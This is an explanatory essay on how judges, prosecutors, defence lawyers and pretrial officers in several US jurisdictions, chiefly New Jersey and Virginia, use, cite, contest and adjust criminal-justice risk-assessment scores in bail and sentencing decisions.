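Unlike the Pennsylvania sentencing judges, who never saw the risk scores, bail judges often hear them from a pretrial officer in open court and can quote them when announcing a decision. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found that judges in four large American courts cited the score when it helped them defend a decision and dismissed it when it did not.

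Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled bail hearings in four urban counties, which Esthappan calls Northwest, Midwest, South and West. The interviews took place by video between July 2022 and July 2023. Esthappan also interviewed 11 pretrial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings in Midwest County. The published findings rest mostly on what the judges said about themselves, with the other interviews as background. Court administrators helped to recruit the judges and may have steered Esthappan towards those who liked the risk-assessment tools.

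### A five-minute hearing

Court staff told Esthappan that a hearing could last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, but most often took about five. The pretrial officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarise the evidence and ask for an outcome, and the judge talks through the case and rules. The judge can keep the defendant in jail, release them on conditions such as cash bail, a curfew or electronic monitoring, or release them on a promise to return to court.

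Until the hearing starts, the judge has only the police arrest report. One judge described the hearings as "fast and furious" and said the papers arrived as the clerk was calling the case. In three of the four counties, judges complained that a shortage of public defenders left some defendants to speak for themselves. One of these judges, whom Esthappan calls Judge Clark, worried that these defendants weren't getting a fair result but could not give them legal advice.

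The score is therefore one of very few pieces of information a judge has. All four tools use the defendant's age, charges and past record. Midwest County's uses nothing else, while the other three also use interview answers about matters such as drug use, education and work.

Caseload pressure made even sceptical judges use the scores. Judge Williams distrusted her county's tool because it relied partly on defendants' own answers and the criminal history might be incomplete. She still found very high or very low scores useful, but she learned nothing from a middling score that she would not have assumed. Judge Brown said he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. But on days when he had run into court without reading anything, he went straight to the score, which also gave him an idea of what the prosecutor would ask for.

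Esthappan treats this as one of the ways judges make their decisions look legitimate. But Brown's account suggests that, at least on his rushed days, he reads the number before he has decided anything and relies on it because he knows little else. A score used like this can change the outcome, and so can any mistake the pretrial officer made in preparing it. Brayne and Christin argue that discretion moves to the people who handle the data. Their argument fitted the court they studied poorly, but it fits Brown's rushed days much better.

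### Two legal duties and a gun

The judges all said the law required them to impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring the defendant back to court, and to protect the public. Judge Davis said she would have liked to use lighter conditions more often, but her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere to send homeless people, so she more often imposed stricter ones.

Judges most often departed from a score when they thought it overstated or understated the danger. Williams asked whether her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment or an unfinished education, which are more common in some groups and do not make a person dangerous. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old with a high score who had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The pretrial office recommended the strictest release conditions or electronic monitoring. Garcia refused because the score reflected a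 long criminal history.

Judge Miller thought judges should follow the tool when they were going to release a defendant on a promise to return, because it drew on far more data than anyone's gut feeling. In other cases, they should usually stay close to it but sometimes had to depart from it. Miller compared this to driving a Tesla on autopilot with both hands on the wheel. But this rule requires judges to form a view of the defendant before they know how much weight to give the score. If the tool is more accurate than gut feeling, it would be most useful when the two disagree.

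Garcia also told Esthappan that scores could be too low because the tool left out juvenile records, victims and weapons. She was especially worried about guns with extended magazines, which hold extra ammunition, and called them "straight up killing machines".

Several months later, Esthappan watched Garcia in court. She dealt with six cases in half an hour, following a script that other judges also used. The seventh defendant faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine. The public defender was arguing for release based on a low score when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. She reminded the court about the weapon and said that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

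This hearing is the study's best check on the interviews, because Garcia did in court what she had said she would do. She had named the exception months before the case came up, so she cannot have invented it to avoid following an inconvenient score. But this is a single hearing, which Esthappan reports because it illustrates the point so well, and it doesn't show how Garcia handled other defendants with guns.

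Her reasoning also has some merit. The gun is relevant to how much harm a new offence might do, which the score does not measure, so a judge can accept a low score and still think the possible harm too great. But the charge was still only an allegation, and Garcia may have counted part of the case against the defendant twice, because Midwest County's tool already counts the current charges, though not the weapon.

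In both of her examples, Garcia gave the seriousness of the current charge more weight than the score. She rejected a high score because the drug charge was trivial and a low one because the gun charge was serious. That looks more like a consistent view of bail than like convenience. Esthappan objects that courts adopted the tools to stop judges from deciding by their own moral ranking of charges. The objection holds even if Garcia's ranking is consistent, because the score did not change her view of either case.

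### "Despite the risk score"

Judges in South and West counties had to stand for re-election, and judges in all four counties worried about public reaction. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the mistake is on the news, but nobody sees the mistake when a judge jails someone who could safely have been released. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who faced drug and gun charges in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay bail of $7,500. Nobody can check whether he would have come back to court if he had been released.

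Judge Jones told Esthappan that when stories about released defendants came on the news, every judge thought it could have been them. South County's judges had a rule named after the local newspaper, which one defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow" for a decision made today. Judge Anderson described people shouting on a judge's front lawn, or calling the judge a racist on social media, where judicial ethics prevented the judge from replying.

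Under this pressure, a judge can cite a risk score to defend a decision. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with a set phrase: "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." The judge says this before hearing the evidence or deciding anything, so it lends the tool's authority to all of the day's decisions, including the ones that will go against the score.

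When judges decided against the score, they said "despite the [risk score]" and added a few words about the case. An invented example is "Despite the low risk score, the court finds these allegations very troubling." The phrase records that the judge considered the score, so a lawyer can't easily complain that the judge overlooked it. It doesn't explain why the score was wrong or mattered less than something else.

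A careful judge might use the same word, since good legal reasoning includes the evidence on the other side. The explanation that follows is therefore what matters. Esthappan found these explanations perfunctory, but did not count them or compare them with the ones judges gave when they agreed with the score. Garcia also gave a short explanation in the gun case, but he cited a specific fact that the tool left out.

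### Do scores mainly excuse harsher decisions?

Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores especially to justify punitive decisions. If so, a reform meant to reduce jailing has made jailing easier to defend. The study's examples are unevenly spread across the four combinations of high or low score and jail or release.

| Score | Decision | How the judge can treat the score | Example in Esthappan's study |
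|---|---|---|---|
| High | Detention or strict conditions | Cite it | No individual case |
| High | Lighter conditions | Set it aside | Garcia and the 62-year-old |
| Low | Detention | Set it aside | Garcia and the extended magazine |
| Low | Release | Cite it | Judge Hall and the victim |

The claim depends most on the top row, where a judge cites a high score to justify locking someone up, but the study gives no detailed example of this. The clearest account of a judge using a score to justify a decision after the fact comes from Judge Hall, and it concerns letting defendants out of jail. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," he said, for doing something a victim does not want. When a victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall explains that the court is guided by a risk assessment and that the law and the score determine his job.

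Hall's account also fits Esthappan's own description of the politics, in which judges faced no backlash for being harsher than the score suggested. A judge would therefore need an excuse much more when releasing someone over a victim's objections than when detaining someone. On that reasoning, scores should be most useful to lenient judges.

But scores can push judges towards detention even when judges never cite them as a reason to detain. Before a court adopts a tool, a judge who releases a man later arrested for robbery can say that nobody could have known. Once the file contains a high score, a reporter can ask why the judge ignored it. A low score puts no similar pressure on a judge who wants to detain. The tool therefore makes it riskier to release high-scoring defendants and somewhat safer to release low-scoring ones. The overall effect depends on how many decisions change in each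 group, which interviews cannot measure.

Kentucky judges had long received a risk level for each defendant. In the spring of 2011, about 90 per cent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of those. In June the legislature passed a law recommending release without money bail at both levels. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

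The tool's scores ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or above counted as high risk. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants who scored just below that line with those who scored just above it. The two groups had nearly the same measured risk, but only those below the line got the new recommendation. As McKay reports, lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent just below the line and did not change just above it. The scoring formula had not changed, so better prediction can't explain the difference.

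Albright's explanation is that judges could now blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. They might also have followed the recommendation because they saw following it as the new norm or respected the legislature, and these motives can't be told apart from the data. In any case, the study counts against the idea that risk tools mainly make harsh decisions easier. It also suggests that a score alone may do little to protect a judge from blame. Kentucky's judges had the risk levels all along, but far more of them chose leniency near the cutoff once there was a legal recommendation based on those levels.

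A score may no longer protect judges from blame after a widely reported crime. Esthappan cites work by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges became more likely to impose harsher terms than the tool suggested after an event such as a released defendant's arrest for a violent crime. These events were unrelated to the next defendant and did not change that person's risk. The finding supports Esthappan's account of judges' fear, though these judges were overriding the scores to be harsh, not using them as an excuse.

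A narrower and more defensible version of Esthappan's claim is that a better formula will not help if judges use the same score differently for black and white defendants. Many reformers hope to make the tools fairer by removing biased data or correcting the formula. But a judge could still release one defendant because of a low score and detain another, with the same charge and score, "despite" it. If judges make that choice differently by race, the standard opening phrase will make the unequal treatment harder to see. Esthappan did not test whether they do, but recommends work of this kind, which would take a large set of transcripts coded for the score, the decision and the judge's stated reason.

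### Judges who say they welcome the scores

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues found more enthusiastic judges in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, for which they interviewed judges in three cities that were early users of the Public Safety Assessment. Every judge saw some value in the assessment. Those who liked it most said it quickly pulled together what they wanted to know anyway, such as missed court dates, violence and recent convictions.

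The researchers hoped the tool would help judges check their hunches. Experiments by other scholars had shown that judges, like everyone else, rely on quick intuition and make predictable errors. A score that contradicts a judge's first impression might prompt them to reconsider. One judge described trying to do this, saying it was hard to get used to releasing someone charged with burglary when data from a million cases suggested that the person would not do it again.

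The judges who most favoured the tool tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached. They recommended it for younger and less experienced colleagues. One called it "fantastic" for judges who did not feel confident enough to go deeper, a group in which he apparently did not include himself. He would override it if there was a weapons charge or the defendant had known mental health problems. These judges used their intuition to correct the score, although the score was intended as a check on their intuition.

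Their overrides could be more lenient or stricter than the tool's recommendation. One judge objected that people repeatedly arrested for being a public nuisance often missed court, so the tool scored them as very high risk and recommended against release. She thought this was counterproductive and was inclined to override it. In domestic violence cases, several judges wanted the police report, the victim's statement and an assessment of the danger to the victim's life before accepting a recommendation. If the victim was frightened, they might be stricter than the tool suggested. Garcia's two examples follow the same pattern.

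Esthappan notes that in an earlier survey by the same team, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores. In that survey, 79 per cent also said the tool always or often informed their release decisions. The second answer is compatible with selective use, because a judge who looks at every score and then detains half the low-risk defendants "despite" it could honestly say the tool informed those decisions. The survey covered only about 40 judges, all in places that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment.

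Judges vary widely in how often they follow release recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, from the American research organisation RAND, reports that 15 per cent of judges followed them less than 40 per cent of the time and 22 per cent did so more than 70 per cent of the time, so an average rate of agreement describes neither group.

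Judges usually defend an override by saying that they know things the tool does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this with decisions from one American city between October 2016 and March 2020. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm and most did not. This is a serious problem for judges who think the tool is only for less confident colleagues. It is less of a problem for Garcia's argument about guns if the comparison counts a minor offence and a shooting as equal failures.

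The most favorable views of risk scores come from Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which adopted COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 questions, in 2009. For *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) conducted six interviews there and at state level, with court officials, lawyers, administrators and an elected representative. They argue that a score changes the kind of decision an official faces, because the official now has at least an estimate of the odds that a person will reoffend, where before they had no idea. The interviewees spoke in similar terms, and one compared a judge without a risk tool to someone throwing a dart at a board.

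COMPAS assessments had become routine. When lawyers brought a plea agreement to court, the judge would first ask whether anyone had done an assessment, and the lawyers needed a good reason if nobody had. The scores also seem to have made some outcomes more lenient. One interviewee said that prosecutors had been reluctant to offer lighter terms to people accused of supplying marijuana for the first time, because they could not tell who was a serious dealer, but that a low score made them more willing.

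Hartmann and Wenzelburger had expected officials to value the tool as protection from blame, but no interviewee mentioned this, and they conclude that reducing uncertainty mattered more. That conclusion is weak, because they chose not to ask about blame directly and acknowledge that people may have kept quiet about it. One interviewee did say that a decision-maker who had used all the available information could act "with a clear conscience". This reasoning guards against self-reproach, but it would also serve as a defence against blame from others.

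The choice of county matters too. Hartmann and Wenzelburger picked Eau Claire because it was a front-runner in this kind of decision-making, and most of their interviewees had helped decide whether and how to adopt the tools, so they were assessing their own reform. Many of the judges in Esthappan's study had more reason to doubt the scores. Judges in South County, who hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, were more sceptical than those elsewhere.

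## Prosecutors and defence lawyers who argue over the score in New Jersey and Virginia

The bail judges Esthappan interviewed quoted the score when it suited them. Lawyers have even more reason to do so, because their job is to win the argument. New Jersey is a good place to study how they argue, since its bail law gives judges several official indications of risk and lets lawyers dispute all of them. Robson (2024) examined these disputes in *Risk Roulette*, a Harvard dissertation, using observed hearings, interviews with prosecutors and defence lawyers, archives and data from more than 560 cases.

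### What a New Jersey judge has to weigh

In 2012, about 12 per cent of the people in New Jersey's jails were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less, according to *Dismantling the Master's Algorithm* (Robson 2024), an essay from the same research. The Criminal Justice Reform Act, which took effect in January 2017, almost ended cash bail and required judges to consider a risk score, for which the state chose the Public Safety Assessment.

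Soon after an arrest, police and prosecutors see a preliminary score. They choose between a summons, which lets the person go home until a court date, and a warrant, which means jail. If they choose a warrant, a pretrial officer completes the full assessment within 48 hours. A prosecutor who wants to keep the defendant in jail until trial must ask for a detention hearing.

The judge starts from a presumption of release, except when the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. The prosecutor can overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would bring the defendant back to court, protect the public and prevent interference with the case. The judge can consider the charge, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and the pretrial officer's recommendation. A judge who rejects the recommendation has to explain why.

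The assessment rates the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of violence is elevated. To reach a recommendation, the officer then applies a separate decision matrix, which the courts call the Decision Making Framework. The version in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, and the officer can reach "No Release Recommended" in several ways.

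| Reason for "No Release Recommended" | Depends on the score? |
|---|---|
| Murder, or a charge that carries a life sentence | No |
| Certain gun offences, or certain serious offences combined with a gun charge | No |
| A score of 6 on either scale | Yes |
| A violence flag and a violent current charge | Yes |
| Other listed charges, such as first-degree robbery, carjacking, sexual assault or escape | No |
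| Two earlier arrests with charges still pending | No |

If none of these applies, the officer looks up the two scores on a grid. The most lenient recommendation is release with little or no supervision, the strictest is "no release", and the second strictest is electronic monitoring or home detention. Some other violent or weapons charges raise the recommendation by one level. If the charge is too minor for detention to be legal, the officer changes a "no release" recommendation to release with regular check-ins.

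### The lowest score and a recommendation to detain

In June 2017 Hassan Travis turned himself in to the police in Essex County, who suspected him of robbing a man of $25 and shooting at him. Travis had no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates, so he scored 1 on both scales, the lowest possible. But because the charge was first-degree robbery, the recommendation was "no release". The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which dealt with Travis's appeal and another defendant's together, describes how the lawyers argued.

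The prosecutor cited the recommendation, along with the violence of the crime, a fingerprint match and the victim's identification of Travis. The defence pointed to the clean record that had produced the low score, and to Travis's job and local ties. The judge ordered detention for six reasons, including the recommendation.

Both lawyers were using the assessment accurately. The score estimated how likely Travis was to miss court or commit a new offence. The list of charges reflected how much risk officials would accept from people accused of certain crimes. Because the same official report contained both, each lawyer could cite it, and the judge had to decide which part mattered more.

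Robson found that judges' decisions varied with the gap between the score and the recommendation, rather than simply following either one. Judges used the lawyers' arguments to make sense of that gap. In the rare cases where lawyers left out these arguments, judges departed from their usual patterns more often. This suggests that the arguments matter, but it isn't conclusive. A lawyer may say little in a case that is already hopeless or settled, and such cases could have turned out differently anyway.

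When a judge detained Travis, a court rule allowed judges to treat a recommendation against release as sufficient evidence for detention. The supreme court removed that wording in 2018 and ruled that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. Justice Albin agreed but noted that a judge who releases a defendant like Travis must still explain the departure from the recommendation, even though the legislature had presumed release for that charge.

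### Attacks on the calculation and attacks on its use

Robson distinguishes two kinds of attack on a score or recommendation. In a substantive attack, a lawyer argues that the tool omits a variable, makes a calculation error or gives an inaccurate result for the defendant. In a procedural attack, the lawyer argues that the court is using the tool improperly, even if the calculation is correct.

The scores given to Jonathan Mercedes, the other defendant in the supreme court case, show how a substantive attack works. After one arrest on 4 August 2017, a pretrial officer prepared two assessments of him. In the first, for a road-rage shooting in July, Mercedes scored 4 for both missing court and new criminal activity. In the second, for heroin that police found in his car after the arrest, he scored 5 for missing court and 6 for new criminal activity. The second assessment listed the same record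 but also counted the shooting as a pending charge. According to Robson, a pending charge adds one point to the raw total for missing court and three to the one for new criminal activity, before software converts the totals to six-point scales.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the second assessment:

- The defence lawyer said the score was too high. Mercedes had not known about the shooting charges, and counting them was "almost like double-dipping".
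- The prosecutor relied on the recommendation against release, and also stressed Mercedes's drug record and nine missed court dates. A prosecutor could even have called the score too low, because the tool asks only whether someone has any missed dates more than two years old, and Mercedes had eight.

The trial judge disregarded the pending charge and ordered Mercedes's release. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the shooting did not count as a pending charge, because Mercedes had never been arrested and released on it and had no court date for it. The mistake may have come from a form that dated his arrest 8 August instead of 4 August. But the court also thought the judge had given too little weight to the missed court dates, and sent the case back for a new decision.

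Prosecutors can also argue that a low score is misleading if they find a juvenile record, a federal conviction or a conviction from another state, all of which the tool omits. In *State v. C.W.* (2017), published by New Jersey Courts, prosecutors appealed in a case where low scores had left out a juvenile record. The appeals court held that judges could consider a sex offender's official risk classification, which is not part of the score. Defence lawyers bring up other omissions, such as a client's health or progress in drug treatment.

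A procedural attack leaves the number alone. If the prosecution did not hand over the score in time, a defence lawyer can ask the judge to exclude it. Since the 2018 ruling, the defence can also argue that a recommendation based only on the charge isn't enough to justify detention. (Robson's essay attributes some of these recommendations to scores raised by the current charge. Travis's score was as low as possible, so in his case the list of charges was responsible.)

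The two kinds of attack can overlap. Mercedes's lawyer disputed a calculation, but the answer depended on the official definition of a pending charge. Such definitions matter to lawyers because one changed answer can alter both the score and the recommendation.

### The same lawyer on both sides of the argument

Robson reports that a lawyer might call the score accurate for one defendant and inaccurate for another on the same day. The state's public defender and two legal organisations had published a training manual that told lawyers to prepare arguments about the score's accuracy, whatever the score was. They could stress its statistical validity if it helped the client; otherwise they were to check the calculation, find out what had raised the score and play down those factors. Lawyers who rejected the tool altogether lost credibility with judges.

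Lawyers are supposed to argue for one side, so switching positions like this is weak evidence of what they think of the tool, though it would make a judge seem biased. Some of the ten lawyers in Robson's pilot interviews strongly opposed the tool, and others thought it was better than cash bail or generally fair.

Some lawyers also used a three-day postponement, meant for preparation, in the hope of getting a different judge. Others repeatedly appealed against a judge who followed the tool too closely or ignored it too often. They rarely won, but one interviewee said that an appeals court might agree with them after "sometimes six, seven, eight appeals". Other interviewees thought that a run of appeals could make a judge more careful. The judiciary refused to let Robson interview judges, so this account of the lawyers' influence comes from the lawyers themselves.

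Robson calls these tactics "resistance lawyering", meaning working within an unjust system to reduce its harm and eventually dismantle it. The essay argues that even unsuccessful challenges build a legal record that a higher court might later use against the tool. The term fits defence lawyers who want to abolish the tool, but not a lawyer who only wants to get a client home, or the prosecutors, who Robson says use the same tactics. Challenges can also strengthen the system. The appeals by Travis and by the prosecutors in Mercedes's case led to a clearer court rule and a published definition of "pending charge", and the tool remained in use.

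### Prosecutors outside the hearing

Prosecutors make important decisions before any judge hears the case. Under a directive from the New Jersey Attorney General (2016), some preliminary scores created a presumption in favour of a warrant, as did some facts unrelated to the score. A person could therefore spend up to two days in jail because of a high score before a lawyer could challenge it.

Prosecutors then decide whether to ask for detention. In the law's first year, 44,319 defendants faced charges on warrants, and prosecutors sought detention in 19,366 cases, fewer than half. They or the courts dropped 5,350 of these requests before a hearing, and judges granted 8,043 of the remaining 14,016, or 57 per cent. The figures do not show how often a low score persuaded prosecutors not to ask for detention.

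Law enforcement officials also tried to change the rules behind the recommendations. In April 2017, three months after the law took effect, the New Jersey Attorney General's *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* (2017) reported the views of police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify the tool and the matrix. The following month, the state supreme court approved changes that would produce recommendations to detain people accused of certain gun crimes or of reoffending while on release. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* credits the proposal to the courts' own administrative office. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the letter had some influence.

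A 2022 state law went further by requiring a recommendation against release for specified gun offences and letting judges treat that recommendation as enough evidence to overcome the presumption of release. For those offences, this restored a power that the supreme court had removed four years earlier. Grant (2022) stressed in *Criminal Justice Reform*, a set of instructions to judges, that the law did not create a presumption of detention and that prosecutors still had to prove their case. Even so, a prosecutor with such a recommendation starts the hearing in a stronger position, whatever the defendant's score.

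Changing the matrix is more effective than contesting scores one at a time. Persuading a judge to disregard a score of 1 affects only that case, while adding a charge to the list affects every later defendant accused of that crime. Changing the matrix also leaves the scores intact, so officials can continue to describe the tool as objective.

Evidence about individual prosecutors is limited. Robson interviewed some and watched them in court, but the essay mainly describes defence tactics. The studies by Esthappan, by Brayne and Christin, and by Hartmann and Wenzelburger cover prosecutors only alongside judges and other officials. None of these is a study of a prosecutor's office at work, where a researcher could see a score arrive and ask why a prosecutor did or did not seek detention.

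### Distrust written into the rules

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on a formula even when it predicts better than they do. Robson applies the idea to institutions, using "institutional algorithmic aversion" for laws and rules that require officials to use a tool but limit its authority by making them consider other views of risk. In New Jersey, those views come from the legislature, the matrix, the prosecutor and the defence.

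Robson separates the score from the recommendation, which helps to explain decisions that a study of judges' attitudes would misread. A judge who detains someone with a score of 1 may like the tool and may be following the official recommendation. A researcher who compared only scores and decisions would count this as distrust of the tool, but one who compared recommendations and decisions would count it as compliance.

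"Aversion" is less convincing as a description of all the rules. Legislators who fully trusted the score would still want judges to hear about the strength of the evidence, because the score does not measure it. Like Judge Garcia in the gun case, they might consider how much harm a new crime could do as well as how likely it was. One rule favours the tool, since judges must explain why they reject its recommendation but not why they accept it. The changes for gun charges look more like a political judgement about which releases would be intolerable than a finding that the scores were wrong.

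Robson also warns that these rules let people close to the judge undo progressive reforms. *Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) provides some support for this. In 330 cases from virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom, judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. Most defendants either stayed in jail or got the strictest form of monitoring, even when the tool rated them as lower risk. Judges were more likely to depart from the tool when, for example, the defendant was already under monitoring or faced several charges.

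Those defendants were not typical, because prosecutors were already seeking to detain them. New Jersey has greatly reduced its pretrial jail population since the reform, so any rollback by lawyers and officials has been only partial.

### Plea bargaining in Virginia

Virginia uses a risk score later, when judges sentence people convicted of larceny, fraud and some drug crimes. Its Nonviolent Risk Assessment is meant to divert from prison the lowest-risk quarter of people who would otherwise go there. The larceny score is based on age, sex, earlier felony convictions, earlier time in jail or prison, and whether the person was under legal supervision at the time of the crime. The form recommends an alternative such as probation or treatment for people who score below a cutoff, and the ordinary sentencing guidelines apply to those above it.

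Many of these sentences depend on a plea bargain, a guilty plea in return for a lighter charge or sentence. The lawyers negotiate in private, so a courtroom observer would not hear whether they discussed the score. Monahan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Risk assessment in sentencing and plea bargaining*, pointed out that research had concentrated on judges and neglected how lawyers' arguments might affect them. Their survey of 70 Virginia lawyers found a statistically significant difference between prosecutors and defence lawyers over the role of reoffending risk in sentencing hearings and plea bargaining.

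To explain the difference, Metz, Monahan and colleagues interviewed 30 prosecutors and defence lawyers for *Valid or voodoo?* (2020). One reason was that prosecutors thought they represented the general public, while defence lawyers thought they represented the individual defendant. Prosecutors were also more likely to believe that past behaviour strongly predicts future behaviour.

A defence lawyer and a prosecutor could use the same figure to argue for different outcomes in a negotiation. In a hypothetical case, a woman charged with larceny has a low-risk score. In the research behind the current version of the tool, 19 per cent of low-risk property offenders were convicted of another felony within three years of release. Her lawyer, concerned for the client, can say that about four in five people like her had no new felony conviction, and ask for probation. The prosecutor, concerned about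 future victims, can reply that about one in five did, and ask who will compensate the next shop if she steals again.

The disagreement about past behaviour is partly factual. Among drug offenders, 44 per cent of the higher-risk group were convicted of another felony, compared with 12 per cent of the low-risk group. The tool uses criminal history among other factors, so these figures give prosecutors some support. But more than half of the higher-risk group had no new felony conviction, so defence lawyers have good reason to reject the idea that a client's record settles whether the client will reoffend.

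Prosecutors and defence lawyers were equally likely to say that the tool was no more valid than their own professional intuition. The reconviction figures show that the tool can separate groups with different risks, but nobody compared its predictions with the lawyers', so it is unclear whether experienced lawyers could do this as well.

Shared scepticism doesn't necessarily stop lawyers from using the score. New Jersey lawyers argued for its validity when it helped them, and a Virginia defence lawyer could do the same with a recommendation for probation while privately doubting the formula. Thirty interviews can't show how often a score changed an offer. To find out, researchers would need records of offers made before and after the lawyers saw the score, or access to the negotiations.

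A low-risk recommendation is also more useful in a negotiation if the judge is likely to follow it. Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia's circuit judges, and 85 replied, a response rate of 53 per cent. *Assessing Risk* (2019) reports that a strong majority of respondents said they usually considered the tool's results. About 12 per cent, including one who wrote "I also don't go to psychics", were uncomfortable with risk assessment or preferred their own judgement.

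Many judges objected for a more practical reason: 70 per cent said that local treatment programmes were less than adequate, and another 5 per cent said they hardly existed. In the state's 2016 data, only 42 per cent of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence, and the rate for individual judges ranged from 7 to 85 per cent. Courts in areas with more treatment services were more likely to impose alternatives that did not involve jail. A defence lawyer in an area with few services may therefore gain little from a low score, even if the prosecutor and the judge both believe it.

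## Virginia pretrial officers who adjust the score before the judge sees it

Virginia's pretrial score is separate from the one lawyers use in plea bargaining and sentencing. Pretrial officers produce it, usually after interviewing the defendant in jail, and then recommend to the judge whether to release him. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found officers changing the answers, contradicting the result and adding comments that weaken it before the judge reads the report.

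Sarah Riley, a communication researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 74 people in two phases. The first 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, most of them from places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations. They described so much local variation, even among places with the same tool, that Riley concentrated on Virginia. All 35 pretrial agencies there shared a tool, a database and a state regulator, so differences between them had to come from something else, such as the staff or local arrangements. Riley interviewed 48 people in Virginia and reached 22 of the agencies. Sixteen of the 48 were public defenders, and most of the others were pretrial officers or their supervisors. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, watched bail hearings and went into two jails.

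### From eight answers to a recommendation

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument has eight questions. The points below come from the state's manual for officers, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021).

| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Already under supervision, such as probation? | 2 |
| Current charge of felony drugs, theft or fraud? | 3 |
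| Another charge pending? | 2 |
| Any earlier adult conviction? | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates? | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions? | 1 |
| Unemployed at the time of arrest? | 1 |
| History of drug abuse? | 2 |
| Highest possible total | 14 |

Officers can answer most of these from the charges and official records, but the answers about work and drug use depend heavily on the interview. The software adds up the points and converts the total into one of six risk levels. The officer then selects the most serious type of charge, and a decision matrix called the Praxis gives a recommendation.

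| Most serious charge | Recommendation becomes "detain" at |
|---|---|
| Violent felony or firearm offence | 5 points (level 3) |
| Violent misdemeanour | 9 points (level 5) |
| Any other charge the matrix covers | 11 points (level 6) |

Below these totals, the recommendation is release, with supervision ranging from none to a weekly meeting with a pretrial officer. The matrix does not cover some charges, including murder, manslaughter and probation violations.

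Suppose police arrest a man for illegally carrying a concealed pistol. He has an old conviction and another charge pending, which give him four points, and he works 25 hours a week in a warehouse. If the officer records him as employed, he stays at four points, which is level 2, and the recommendation is release with weekly meetings. Recording him as unemployed would add a point, moving him to level 3 and changing the recommendation to detention. Answering "yes" to drug abuse would have the same effect, because it would add two points.

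Between levels 2 and 3, the risk changes much less than the recommendation does. *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018), a presentation to a state working group, covers defendants whom pretrial agencies supervised after release. At level 2, 9.8 per cent missed court, were arrested again or broke their release conditions, compared with 14.9 per cent at level 3. For new arrests alone, the rates were 3.6 and 5.4 per cent.

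A one-point answer changes the choice between release and detention only for a defendant just below the line. For most charges, few people come near it, because only 3 per cent of defendants in Rose's figures reached level 6. For violent felonies and gun charges, however, the line runs between levels 2 and 3, which each held 23 per cent of defendants. An officer's reading of one borderline answer therefore matters most for these charges, where a mistaken release would frighten people most.

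### Interviews that never happen

Some defendants get no score. Pretrial officers can interview a defendant only if the jail's correctional officers bring him to a secure room. In one Virginia jurisdiction, pretrial officers suspected that jail staff saved themselves the trouble by reporting that defendants had refused interviews when they had not. Elsewhere, jail staff asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency without explaining what it was or how an interview might help. One manager raised the problem with the sheriff but concluded that little would change, because the sheriff's office was far from the jail and nobody monitored what staff said to defendants there.

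This is the pretrial officers' account, and jail staff might give a different one. If the officers are right, the behaviour looks more like the work-saving shortcuts Lipsky described than like resistance to risk scores. The jail staff may have had no opinion about the scores.

The defendant can suffer either way. When an officer doesn't complete an assessment, the software lists possible reasons, including that the defendant declined the interview, behaved badly or was incapacitated by drink or drugs. A refusal that a jailer invented would go on file as the defendant's own choice. A public defender told Riley that a note about an uncooperative defendant "is used against the client", although not wanting to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with returning to court.

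The director of Prince William County's agency says in APPR's *A Statewide Focus on Pretrial Data* that the agency assessed only about 80 per cent of people under the old tool. The figure doesn't show how many of the rest refused, how many the jail never asked, and how many the agency missed for other reasons.

### One rule, two readings

The manual counts a defendant as employed if he worked regularly for at least 20 hours a week. It adds no unemployment point for full-time students, retired people or those who care for a child or a disabled or elderly relative. One officer told Riley in a video interview that he applied the 20-hour minimum and didn't care whether the person paid tax on the income. "I'm no Uncle Sam, man," he said. When Riley later visited his office, one of his colleagues told her that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count.

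The warehouse worker would get a recommendation for release from one of these officers and for detention from the other. Neither officer was trying to obtain a particular result, so this isn't strategic data entry. The agency hadn't noticed the difference, and Riley might have missed it too if she had relied on the first interview.

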